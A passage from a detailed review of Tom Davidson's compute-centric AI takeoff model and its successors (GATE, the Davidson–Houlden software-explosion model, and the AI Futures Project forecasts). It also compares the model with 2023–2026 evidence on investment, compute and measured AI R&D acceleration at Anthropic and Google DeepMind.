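At 20% automation, the two figures are 1.95 and 1.56. A complete failure to move workers would halve the benefit in the middle of takeoff and reduce it much less near the start. AI research should be far from this worst case if Davidson is right that AI will take over parts of researchers' jobs rather than whole jobs.

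### Investment, economic growth and chips

Davidson did not model why companies would invest more after "wake-up", and he told Ben this was a significant weakness. If AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might be unable to raise more than about $5 billion for a training run, even after investors had woken up.

A limit like that would lengthen takeoff considerably. In the calculation without AI automation, spending would stop contributing, leaving only better chips and algorithms:

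(40% + 31%) ÷ 2.3 = 0.31 orders of magnitude a year

Crossing four orders of magnitude would then take about 13 years instead of eight, even if research budgets kept growing as Davidson expected. Ben's objection therefore remains plausible. Epoch AI was already working on a model in which investors respond to expected profits.

Alexander thought that investment might speed up too late in the model. Davidson's best guess put this "wake-up" at around 2034, which Alexander already considered much too conservative in 2023. One of the engineers later recalled that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander also doubted that wake-up would happen at a single moment, and regarded this as a convenient simplification. Earlier investment would bring AGI forward. It might also make takeoff slightly longer,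 because developers would already be using a large share of the world's chips when AI reached the 20% mark.

Kannegieter also criticized how the model treats economic growth. In the model, AI makes the world richer almost immediately, and a richer world buys more chips. Davidson strongly agreed that his own assumptions were "aggressive and unrealistic", but he doubted that they mattered much. He argued that investment depends mainly on the share of world output that people are willing to spend on AI, so delays in economic growth would make a big difference only if they also delayed wake-up.

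The median growth rates from the simulation support him. Extra economic growth accounts for only about 6% of the growth in effective compute five years before full automation, and about 15% in the last two years. These figures count only its effect on chip spending, and the medians do not all come from the same runs. Removing the extra growth completely would lengthen takeoff by months rather than years in a typical run.

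The model also leaves out shocks such as a war or blockade that cuts off chips from Taiwan. Kannegieter expected new American factories to make little difference for some years, and thought much would have to go right before any other country could replace Taiwan as the leading producer. In his published comment, Davidson replied to the other four arguments but not this one.

Such a shock before the 20% mark would delay AGI without necessarily lengthening takeoff, while one during takeoff would do both. If chip designs kept improving but the number of chips made each year stopped growing, the last three orders of magnitude in Davidson's hand calculation would take 9.7 years instead of 7.5. A large fall in production would cause a longer delay. The model can estimate the effect of a disruption that a user specifies, but not how likely one is.

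### How much extra researchers help

Only one of Kannegieter's five arguments, the one about the parallelisation penalty (λ), included a number. Kannegieter thought Davidson had underestimated how much effort is wasted when rival companies duplicate research and investors back the wrong projects. In the playground, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years with best-guess inputs. The delay was shorter with "aggressive" inputs, which lead to full automation in 2027 when λ is 0.7, and longer with "conservative" inputs.

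A λ of 0.1 is extreme, because doubling the amount of research would then speed up progress by only 7%, compared with 62% when λ is 0.7. Five years is therefore better read as an upper limit on what this objection could add to Davidson's best guess than as a likely correction.

Davidson thought his penalty might be too small, but gave three reasons to doubt that it was far off:

- When money pours into a field, salaries rise, so spending grows faster than the number of researchers. This makes the penalty look larger than it is. Davidson had chosen his growth rates by asking how fast the number of people could rise, so he had already allowed for some of it.
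- A growing field has to hire less able people, whereas the millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first.
- If working in parallel is very inefficient, there is more to gain from running a few AIs very fast. The tenfold advantage that he gave AI for speed, with λ at ⅔, would be about 500-fold with λ at 0.1.

The third reason means that a stronger penalty slows progress before AGI but makes the acceleration steeper once AGI arrives. The playground's results will leave out the steeper acceleration if someone lowers λ without also raising the speed advantage of AI researchers.

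Another reader objected that the model applies the penalty too widely. If AI takes over programming and the same researchers finish their work in half the time, progress should double, because nobody has joined the team to add duplication. With λ at ⅔, progress in the model speeds up only 1.6 times. Kannegieter replied that faster researchers at Microsoft and Google would still be pursuing the same goals as each other. Both points seem right, but the duplication between companies existed before the speedup, so it does not explain why doubling everyone's speed would not double progress. On balance, the discussion gives little reason to move the estimate by close to five years.

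### The slow history of automation

AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, so critics could also question whether it would progress through most of the economy's tasks in less than ten years. Davidson suggested that the games took longer because investment was slower, researchers had no help from AI, and the hand-written programs of the past improved more slowly than modern machine learning does. The gap might also be narrower for jobs than for games if dividing a job between people and AI is difficult. Or the objection might be right, in which case the gap is near the top of his range.

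The comparison would be more useful in orders of magnitude of compute than in years. Davidson's figures for DeepMind's Go program put the gap between an intermediate amateur and the world's best player at one to three orders of magnitude. His best-guess takeoff averages 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, so AI would cross that gap in one to four years. Decades of slow progress are therefore compatible with a short takeoff if AI already has a method that improves as quickly with compute as DeepMind's did. For much of the history of computer Go, nobody had such a method. If some jobs still lack one when AI reaches the 20% mark, they could delay full automation for a long time.

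Ben worried that the argument might prove too much, since the industrial revolution had probably automated 70% or more of earlier work, weighted by its value at the time. Davidson agreed with the figure but did not think it undermined the report. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated that machines had taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing all of them. AI might likewise automate 20% of today's tasks in simple ways that do not lead to automating the rest.

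This would make takeoff longer, and it weakens the 20% mark as a sign that AGI is near. But AI could speed up its own development by doing AI research, which tractors could not do. The comparison with tractors works best if the first 20% of tasks to be automated includes little AI research, and Davidson expected it to include a lot.

A commenter on Alexander's review gave a more recent example, Tesla's self-driving software. It had improved so fast at first that the commenter expected it to work everywhere soon, but three years later it was no more useful around Boston. The model can represent this as a wide gap, but widening the gap without changing the training requirement makes AGI arrive earlier. The commenter's point was that the last tasks are harder than they look, so a user would have to raise the requirement as well to express it.

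### The best cases for fast and slow takeoff

Davidson set out the strongest case he could for each side. The case for a fast takeoff starts from a small gap. Comparing brain size with IQ suggests a gap of about one order of magnitude, and the difficulty of dividing jobs between people and AI also suggests a small one. Spending on AI was still low compared with its potential value, so it could grow 10- to 100-fold very quickly.

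AI would also be speeding up AI research by then. Davidson guessed that research would be about 1.3 times faster if AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks by the 20% mark for the whole economy, and 1.8 times faster if it had automated 40%. He gave a 30% chance of an even larger effect. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and thought it could grow 100-fold.

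For the slow case, he supposed that AI trained with short horizons would earn trillions of dollars, but that full automation would need long horizons and hence a gap of over five orders of magnitude. GPT-3 was not much better than GPT-2, so crossing the gap might need many more steps of that size. Chip production is hard to expand, new researchers need years to become useful, and the returns to hardware research may be running out, which would slow software as well. Data shortages and deployment delays would slow progress further.

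The disagreement is more about the size of the gap than about the speed of progress, as simple division shows:

| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 5-fold growth a year | Years at 100-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 5.7 | 2 |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 11.4 | 4 |

Davidson used the training requirement to limit the size of the gap, but someone confident that the gap is wide can instead infer a higher requirement. If AI needs at least 3e28 2020-FLOP to reach the 20% mark and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, AGI needs at least 3e36. In the playground, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without a requirement of at least 1e38. Anyone who expects such a long takeoff therefore has to believe that AGI is much harder to train than Davidson's best guess, or that something outside the model, such as a shortage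 of data or a deliberate slowdown, will delay it.

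## Later models that kept or replaced its parts

Davidson conceded that his model does not explain why investors would invest faster, and that the share of tasks an AI can do is hard to measure. Later modellers worked on these problems by rebuilding one part of his framework at a time. They usually dropped another part to keep their models manageable, so their results are harder to compare than they seem.

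### GATE and investment that looks ahead

In March 2025 Epoch AI, which had coded Davidson's model, released its own, GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). GATE keeps his chain from effective compute to automated tasks to economic growth and his CES formula for bottlenecks, but sets ρ at −0.65 instead of −0.5. The *GATE* paper also uses Davidson's FLOP gap, his return of 5.2 on hardware research and his method for estimating the limits of chips. GATE's default training requirement is 1e36.5, which Epoch AI based on Cotra's report.

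In GATE, the share of tasks automated rises by a fixed amount with each order of magnitude of compute, from a small starting share to 100%. By default, the full rise takes about six orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess was four, but he counted from 20% automation. GATE takes about 4.8 orders of magnitude to go from 20% to 100%, so the two assumptions are closer than they seem. However, GATE's tasks include physical work, which AI in the model can do without robots.

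GATE mainly changes how investment is determined. In Davidson's model, spending on chips grows by 22% a year once AI can automate 6% of tasks, regardless of the expected return. GATE instead has a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who divides each year's world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how to split computing power between training AI and running it.

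The planner tries to maximize the total value of consumption over time. Consumption a year from now counts about 5% less than the same consumption today, and an extra dollar counts for less as people get richer. Spending more on chips is worthwhile if the output they eventually bring outweighs the consumption people give up now. Because no formula gives the best plan directly, the program starts with a plan for 160 years, simulates the resulting economy, and adjusts the plan in whichever direction raises the total. It repeats this until further changes stop helping, then reports the first 80 years.

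Steep adjustment costs discourage the planner from buying everything at once. If x is the year's new chips as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings give

cost relative to the normal price = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

Adding a quarter of the existing stock of chips in one year costs about twice the normal price. Adding half costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price. About 30% of the stock wears out every year.

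### What GATE gives up

AI does no research in GATE. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money the planner spends on research, so AI can speed up its own development only by making the world richer. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes GATE as splitting research into tasks that AI takes over, as Davidson's model did, but GATE's research equations contain only spending. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% that year, so GATE has no software-only singularity in the usual sense.

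The return of 5.2 that GATE takes from Davidson also shrinks on the way in. In the long run, GATE's equations imply

growth of FLOP per dollar = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of research spending

where φ now measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper starts with λ at 0.4 and picks a φ of 0.077, so that the ratio is 5.2. It then multiplies λ by 0.35 to convert money into research labour and leaves φ as it was, which lowers the ratio to 1.8. Davidson's 5.2 already compared progress with spending, so this looks like an unnecessary correction. The same step lowers the return on software research from 1.25 to 0.44. Epoch AI's documentation for the website lists 5.2 beside the reduced λ, so the paper and the website may not use the same values.

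Algorithms contribute less in GATE, so hardware has to contribute more. The largest training run starts at 5e25 FLOP in 2025. Extra thinking time can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, which lowers the requirement from 1e36.5 to 1e34 FLOP, or 8.3 orders of magnitude above the start. By default, improvement in algorithms is capped at 10,000-fold, which covers four of these. Physical computing has to supply at least the other 4.3, so full automation takes a training run of 1e30 FLOP or more. That is awkward because the paper also cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, which found that delays in moving data could severely limit training somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP.

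### Too much investment instead of too little

Alexander had complained that investment speeds up too late in Davidson's model, but in GATE it speeds up far too early. With the default inputs, the planner immediately puts about a fifth of world output into AI, which Epoch AI called unrealistic when it announced GATE. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 125 times the roughly $200 billion that large AI companies spent in 2024.

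GATE's planner tries to automate quickly because it knows that AI will eventually do every task. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, so reaching full automation even a year earlier is worth an enormous amount. World output in the model then grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% a year requires automating around 50–70% of them. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034.

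Epoch AI added three optional settings to restrain the model:

- An "R&D wedge" makes research look less rewarding to the planner, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries.
- Investor uncertainty lets the planner doubt whether full automation is possible.
- Labour frictions stop people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

Uncertainty about how far automation will go has the largest effect on investment. The planner might start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches 100%. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the paper's formula raises the two remaining probabilities to 60% and 40%. (Epoch AI's documentation splits the discarded 50% evenly, giving 55% and 45%, which is not how probabilities normally update.) A research wedge of 10 barely changes investment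 in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks lowers it from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three settings on, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho took the difference between these figures and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also admitted that GATE might leave out something important that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as good, since the same calculation produced a growth forecast they didn't believe. GATE does show that wake-up can happen before AI earns money, because investors who expect full automation have reason to spend long before it arrives. How much they spend depends heavily on how sure they are.

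GATE has its own playground, where users can save several runs and compare them side by side. They can change inputs one at a time or load sets of low, middle and high values, and switch the three restraints on or off. Users of the 2023 playground choose how fast spending grows, whereas GATE's playground calculates how much spending would be worthwhile after users choose how patient people are and how hard it is to expand chip production. Epoch AI warns that the search for the best plan can fail for some combinations of inputs, and that the results are not its own forecasts.

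### The software loop on its own

GATE kept investment and left out AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, did roughly the opposite. They started from the point when AI can do all AI research and asked what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Their model doesn't predict investment or track the share of tasks AI can do, since AI already does every task that matters to the feedback loop.

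Davidson and Eth had asked whether software progress would speed up or slow down at that point, which depends mostly on r. The size of the resulting jump also depends on how much faster research goes as soon as AI takes it over, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

A simplified calculation shows how these interact. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and each later one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r stays constant until software reaches its limit, the time to get there is:

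| Total improvement available | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 11 months | 4.9 months | 2.6 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2 years | 6.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13 years | 8.2 months | 2.7 months |

When r is well above 1, the limit almost entirely determines the size of the jump but hardly affects how long it lasts. When r is below 1, a distant limit makes little difference in the first year because progress slows long before reaching it.

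Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for these inputs. Their overall guess was a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means the amount that better chips, more spending and better software together had recently produced each year.

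The limit on efficiency is the weakest input to the simulations. Davidson estimated it by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. When a reader objected that the simulations used too narrow a range, Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty was "way bigger" and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. His reply implies that the 20% figure is probably too low.

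In 2023 Davidson covered this stage with a short calculation after the main model had finished. The newer work treats it much more carefully, but can't be used to predict when the stage will begin or how many chips the world will have by then. Better chip designs and larger chip factories could also add to the acceleration. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, covers those feedback loops alongside the one in software.

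### Milestones in place of percentages

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped explain Davidson's framework in 2023, later worked with the forecaster Eli Lifland on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the scenario's final months. They measured most of the progress by what AI can do inside an AI company. Other work, such as translation or accounting, counts only towards the last milestone, superintelligence, which requires AI to be far better than the best professionals at every cognitive task.

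Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", which does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and in many copies. They assume that this AI arrives in March 2027 and that nobody increases training compute afterwards. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people would need to reach it without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

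| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Years to the next milestone, people only | Years to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | | |

Four years of human work would take nearly ten months at a constant speed-up of 5, or two months at 25. In the simulation, the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 during the work, which takes about four months. The simulation also gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The whole process of reaching superintelligence takes about a year at the median.

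The 19 years in the table come from an assumption that Kokotajlo and Lifland call "very similar" to Davidson's, namely that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of an AI's work by a fixed amount. They supposed that it would take ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and another five to match its best. That multiplies total research by 1.5. They defined the superintelligent researcher as twice as far beyond the best human as the best is beyond the median, on a scale that counts doublings. Total research therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

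15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60. The five-year case implies an r of about 4. The ten-year case implies about 2.3, close to the 2 that Davidson used for fully automated research. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred higher values because they gave more weight to jumps in the quality of AI's work.

The speed-ups are softer still. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed ways in which it could help, such as catching errors before an experiment runs, and multiplied the effects together. This gave 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. The second of these began with five current or former employees of AI companies, who had guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone had 30 copies working 30 times as fast:

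5 (their typical answer) × 2 (to count software only) × 2.5 (for making everyone as good as the best) = 25

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from another small survey. The speed-up of 5 for the superhuman coder is based on the same kind of list that gave 417 for the researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave wide 80% intervals, from 2.4 years to a million years for the last human-only step and from June 2027 to after 2100 for superintelligence. The one-year median can't be compared with Davidson's three years because it covers a different period. That period starts when AI can already do all the programming in AI research, probably late in Davidson's takeoff, and continues past AGI into the stage that he expected to take less than a year.

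### Coding and research taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both this forecast and its separate model of when superhuman coders would arrive with a single simulation. The simulation brings back growing compute and the semi-endogenous equation for software. It drops the comparison with brains that Davidson took from Bio Anchors, on the grounds that tests of AI systems now provide better evidence of how far away AGI is.

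The main test is the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of coding task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project guesses what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff, then estimates how much effective compute it will take to get there. It uses effective compute because a straight extrapolation by date would miss changes in the growth of compute and any help from AI itself. Its model also lets each doubling of the time horizon become easier than the last, because steady doubling would never reach the infinite time horizon of an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length.

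After coding, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study, picking experiments and learning from the results. In Davidson's model, AI adds to research mainly by doing more tasks with more copies. The AI Futures Project expects that to help less and less once companies run short of computing power for experiments, but it expects taste to keep helping, because a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well needs half as many.

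This gives a new version of Davidson's condition for a software-only singularity. Better taste speeds up progress, which produces AI with better taste. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before, even if coding and computing power stay the same. The fastest takeoffs in the simulation usually happen this way. In other runs the acceleration fades, and reaching superintelligence requires more chips.

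Full automation of coding arrives three to five years later than in the group's previous model because the new one better represents how AI speeds up research before it can do all of the work. Lifland's inputs give a median of late 2030. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

The simulation gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. Lifland made the larger increase mostly to account for AI that designs chips, builds them and speeds up the rest of the economy. Davidson's model calculated these effects. The newer simulation models research in more detail but leaves them out, so Lifland had to adjust for them by judgement.

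Kokotajlo called it the best existing model of its kind but trusted it less for predicting takeoff than for predicting dates. The AI Futures Project says that some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Davidson said much the same about his own model. The project also reports that, with newer figures for compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives a median date for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. For predicting dates, then, updating the old model's inputs matters about as much as replacing its structure.

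The results below cover different stretches of AI development, so a shorter time in one row does not imply faster progress.

| Model | Measure of capability | Investment | Automation of research | Main bottlenecks | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Share of cognitive tasks | Faster growth after wake-up | AI takes over tasks gradually | Remaining human tasks, equipment, experiments | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
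| *GATE* | Share of all work tasks | A planner chooses it by looking ahead | None; progress depends on spending | Remaining human tasks, cost of adding chips quickly | Growth above 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated |
| Davidson and Houlden | Years of progress at recent rates | None; the stock of chips is fixed | Complete from the start | Harder ideas, limits of software | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under 1 |
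| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Research milestones, then all cognitive tasks | None; training compute is fixed | Speed-up rises from 5 to 2,000 times | Harder ideas, experiments | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project | Coding time horizon, research taste | Projected growth in compute, which may slow | Coding first, then research taste | Experiments, harder ideas | 26% chance of under 1 year from automated coding to superintelligence |

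## How events since 2023 compare with the model

Davidson's simulation starts from the world of 2022, so about four years of events can now be compared with it. They test the inputs better than the results, because analysts track chips and training runs but nobody measures what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can readily automate. Most of the inputs have grown faster than he assumed, even compared with the rates he expected only after wake-up:

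| Quantity | Davidson's rate after wake-up | Approximate recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 3.3× a year | 4.7× a year |
| Computing power of chips | 1.6× a year | 3× a year, AI chips only |
| Number of chips, as a continuous rate | 22% a year | 80% a year, AI chips only |
| Research effort on software, as a continuous rate | 25% a year | 85% a year, staff at AI companies |

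### Training runs and chips

The largest training run of mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but Epoch AI's long-run trend implies roughly 1e27 by spring 2026, about 330 times as much. In Davidson's hand calculation, chip spending, FLOP per dollar and the share of chips used in one run initially grow at a combined 120% a year. At that rate from mid-2022, the largest run would have reached only about 3e26 by then.

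At Davidson's price of $1 an hour for an A100 chip, the 2022 run cost about $8 million. If FLOP per dollar has kept improving by 28% a year, a run of 1e27 FLOP costs about $1 billion. Real costs are higher, because chips never run at full speed and developers also pay for staff and experiments, but the ratio still suggests that spending on the largest run has risen more than 100-fold in under four years. Davidson expected a 400-fold rise by 2030. At the recent pace, spending would reach that level in early 2027.

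The forecast for chips looks even further off, though part of the difference comes from what it counts. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the supply of chips to leading AI companies was growing about threefold a year, a continuous rate of 110%. Subtracting 28% for better chips leaves growth of about 80% in the number of chips, compared with Davidson's 22%. But his figure covers computing hardware worldwide and depends on how fast the industry can build factories. Manufacturers can also supply more chips to AI companies without new factories, by making fewer for games and phones. So he may have been roughly right about factories and still have underestimated the computing power available for AI. Chipmakers' revenue wouldn't show whether he was, because it includes price rises, which the model leaves out.

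The same ambiguity affects the share of the world's computing power used in one training run. In 2022 the largest run used about 0.015% of what the world's graphics processors could do in a year. A run of 1e27 would use 5% of their annual capacity if that capacity had not grown since then, or about 0.08% if it had grown threefold a year. Neither extreme is realistic, but both are below the model's limit of 10%. Developers could enlarge their biggest runs by a factor of between 2 and 120 just by concentrating existing chips, and the upper part of that range would be enough to cross a large part of a narrow gap.

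### Whether wake-up has happened

In the simulation, the investment boom called "wake-up" starts when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The boom and the 6% mark now look like separate events.

Investors have clearly recognised AI's economic potential. In 2023, Davidson put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars a year. Potlogea and Ho used an estimate that large AI companies spent roughly $200 billion in 2024. Revenue growth has also accelerated. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

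Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose even if neither company's own rate did. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it earns most of the revenue.

Whether AI can do 6% of tasks is much less clear. That much automation would be worth about $3 trillion a year. If the frontier companies had started 2026 with combined annual revenue of $30 billion, eightfold growth would take them to $240 billion, about 0.5% of what the world pays for labour. But revenue understates the value of AI, because competition keeps prices below what the work is worth to customers. It also measures deployment, while the 6% refers to what organisations could adopt within a year. AI could therefore have passed 6% in capability while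 earning a small fraction of $3 trillion.

Investment therefore took off about ten years before the model's best-guess wake-up date of 2034, and quite possibly before AI reached the 6% mark. Alexander made this criticism in 2023, and he was right. To match these events in the playground, a user would need to lower the wake-up threshold and raise the growth rates that follow it, because changing only the threshold would start the investment boom earlier but keep it much smaller than the real one.

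### What could show that AI has reached 20%

The 20% mark is harder still to check. A proper test would sample tasks from across the economy, in proportion to what people earned from them in 2020, and give them to both AI and professionals. It would also have to include the cost of checking and correcting the AI's work, and determine whether firms could profitably reorganise around it within a year and whether there were enough chips to do the work at full scale.

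Existing tests cover small parts of this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration, which seems to have begun when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Much of the economy's cognitive work consists of such tasks, so a test based on mathematics and programming could overstate the percentage of all tasks that AI can do.

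Surveys of workers measure use instead. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million Gemini conversations with a survey of more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day, and on average they report saving almost seven hours a week. That would be about 17% of a 40-hour week, which is close to 20%, though the two figures may not be comparable.

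The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because the savings are the scientists' own estimates and scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations. Saving time on a task is also different from handing it over, since a scientist who writes a paper faster with AI is still writing the paper. But the survey records how scientists use AI now, and they might save more time if laboratories spent a year reorganising their work around it.

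The survey is more useful for showing what scientists do with the time they save. They mostly put it into more research, as Davidson assumed when he had people move to tasks AI cannot do. They also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for checking results. These are the bottlenecks his CES formula describes, though the survey does not measure how strong they are.

Nobody has shown or ruled out that AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Low revenue would not rule it out, because deployment can lag behind capability, as Davidson expected. If many firms with enough money and chips spent a year trying to reorganise around AI and could not do so profitably, that would be better evidence against it.

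### Acceleration at Anthropic

The model predicts that AI will take over AI research before most other work, and AI companies can observe this directly. The most detailed study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

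Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached this estimate. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

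The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Either the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

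The estimate also depends on models that are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and no change in the underlying pace.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of its reasons are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to update Davidson's inputs. Much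 of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

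### What a doubling implies about automation

Doubling the pace of capabilities progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors report supplied the model's training requirement, now works at METR but did not take part in this study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons backwards from the result in three steps.

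First, capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If the two had been contributing equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast for algorithms.

Second, better algorithms take both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

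2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Third, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. That brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, although people's estimates of their own speed-up are not very reliable.

Davidson's formula can convert this into a share of tasks. With his ρ of −0.5, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies the output of labour by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. A tenfold increase therefore implies AI does between 54% and 90% of researchers' tasks. If the true speed-up in capabilities is 1.4, the first two steps give a threefold increase in labour, which implies a share of roughly 30% to 70%.

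Davidson thought AI might do about 40% of the tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. On that assumption, the higher figures would mean AI can already do more than 20% of cognitive tasks. But the assumption was a guess, and automation of AI research may be much further ahead of automation in the rest of the economy than he supposed. The higher figures are also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers may have handed over the tasks that took most of their time while keeping the most important ones. The CES formula treats tasks as equally important, so it would not capture this difference.

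### No clear acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some components are being automated, with people still involved in them.

These findings are compatible with each other and with the model. If AI does 10% of software research tasks, research input in the simple Cobb–Douglas version grows by 32.5% a year instead of 25%. Algorithms improve slowly in response, and they are only one part of capabilities, so a company could easily miss the effect in its results. A large effect appears only when AI does much more of the work. DeepMind may be at an earlier stage than Anthropic, or it may have measured the same stage differently.

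A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase means AI helping people to design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be a major factor in progress without progress speeding up, for example if it only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. An interview is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, so his remark does not overturn the October finding, but it does make it less certain that the finding still described the lab in December.

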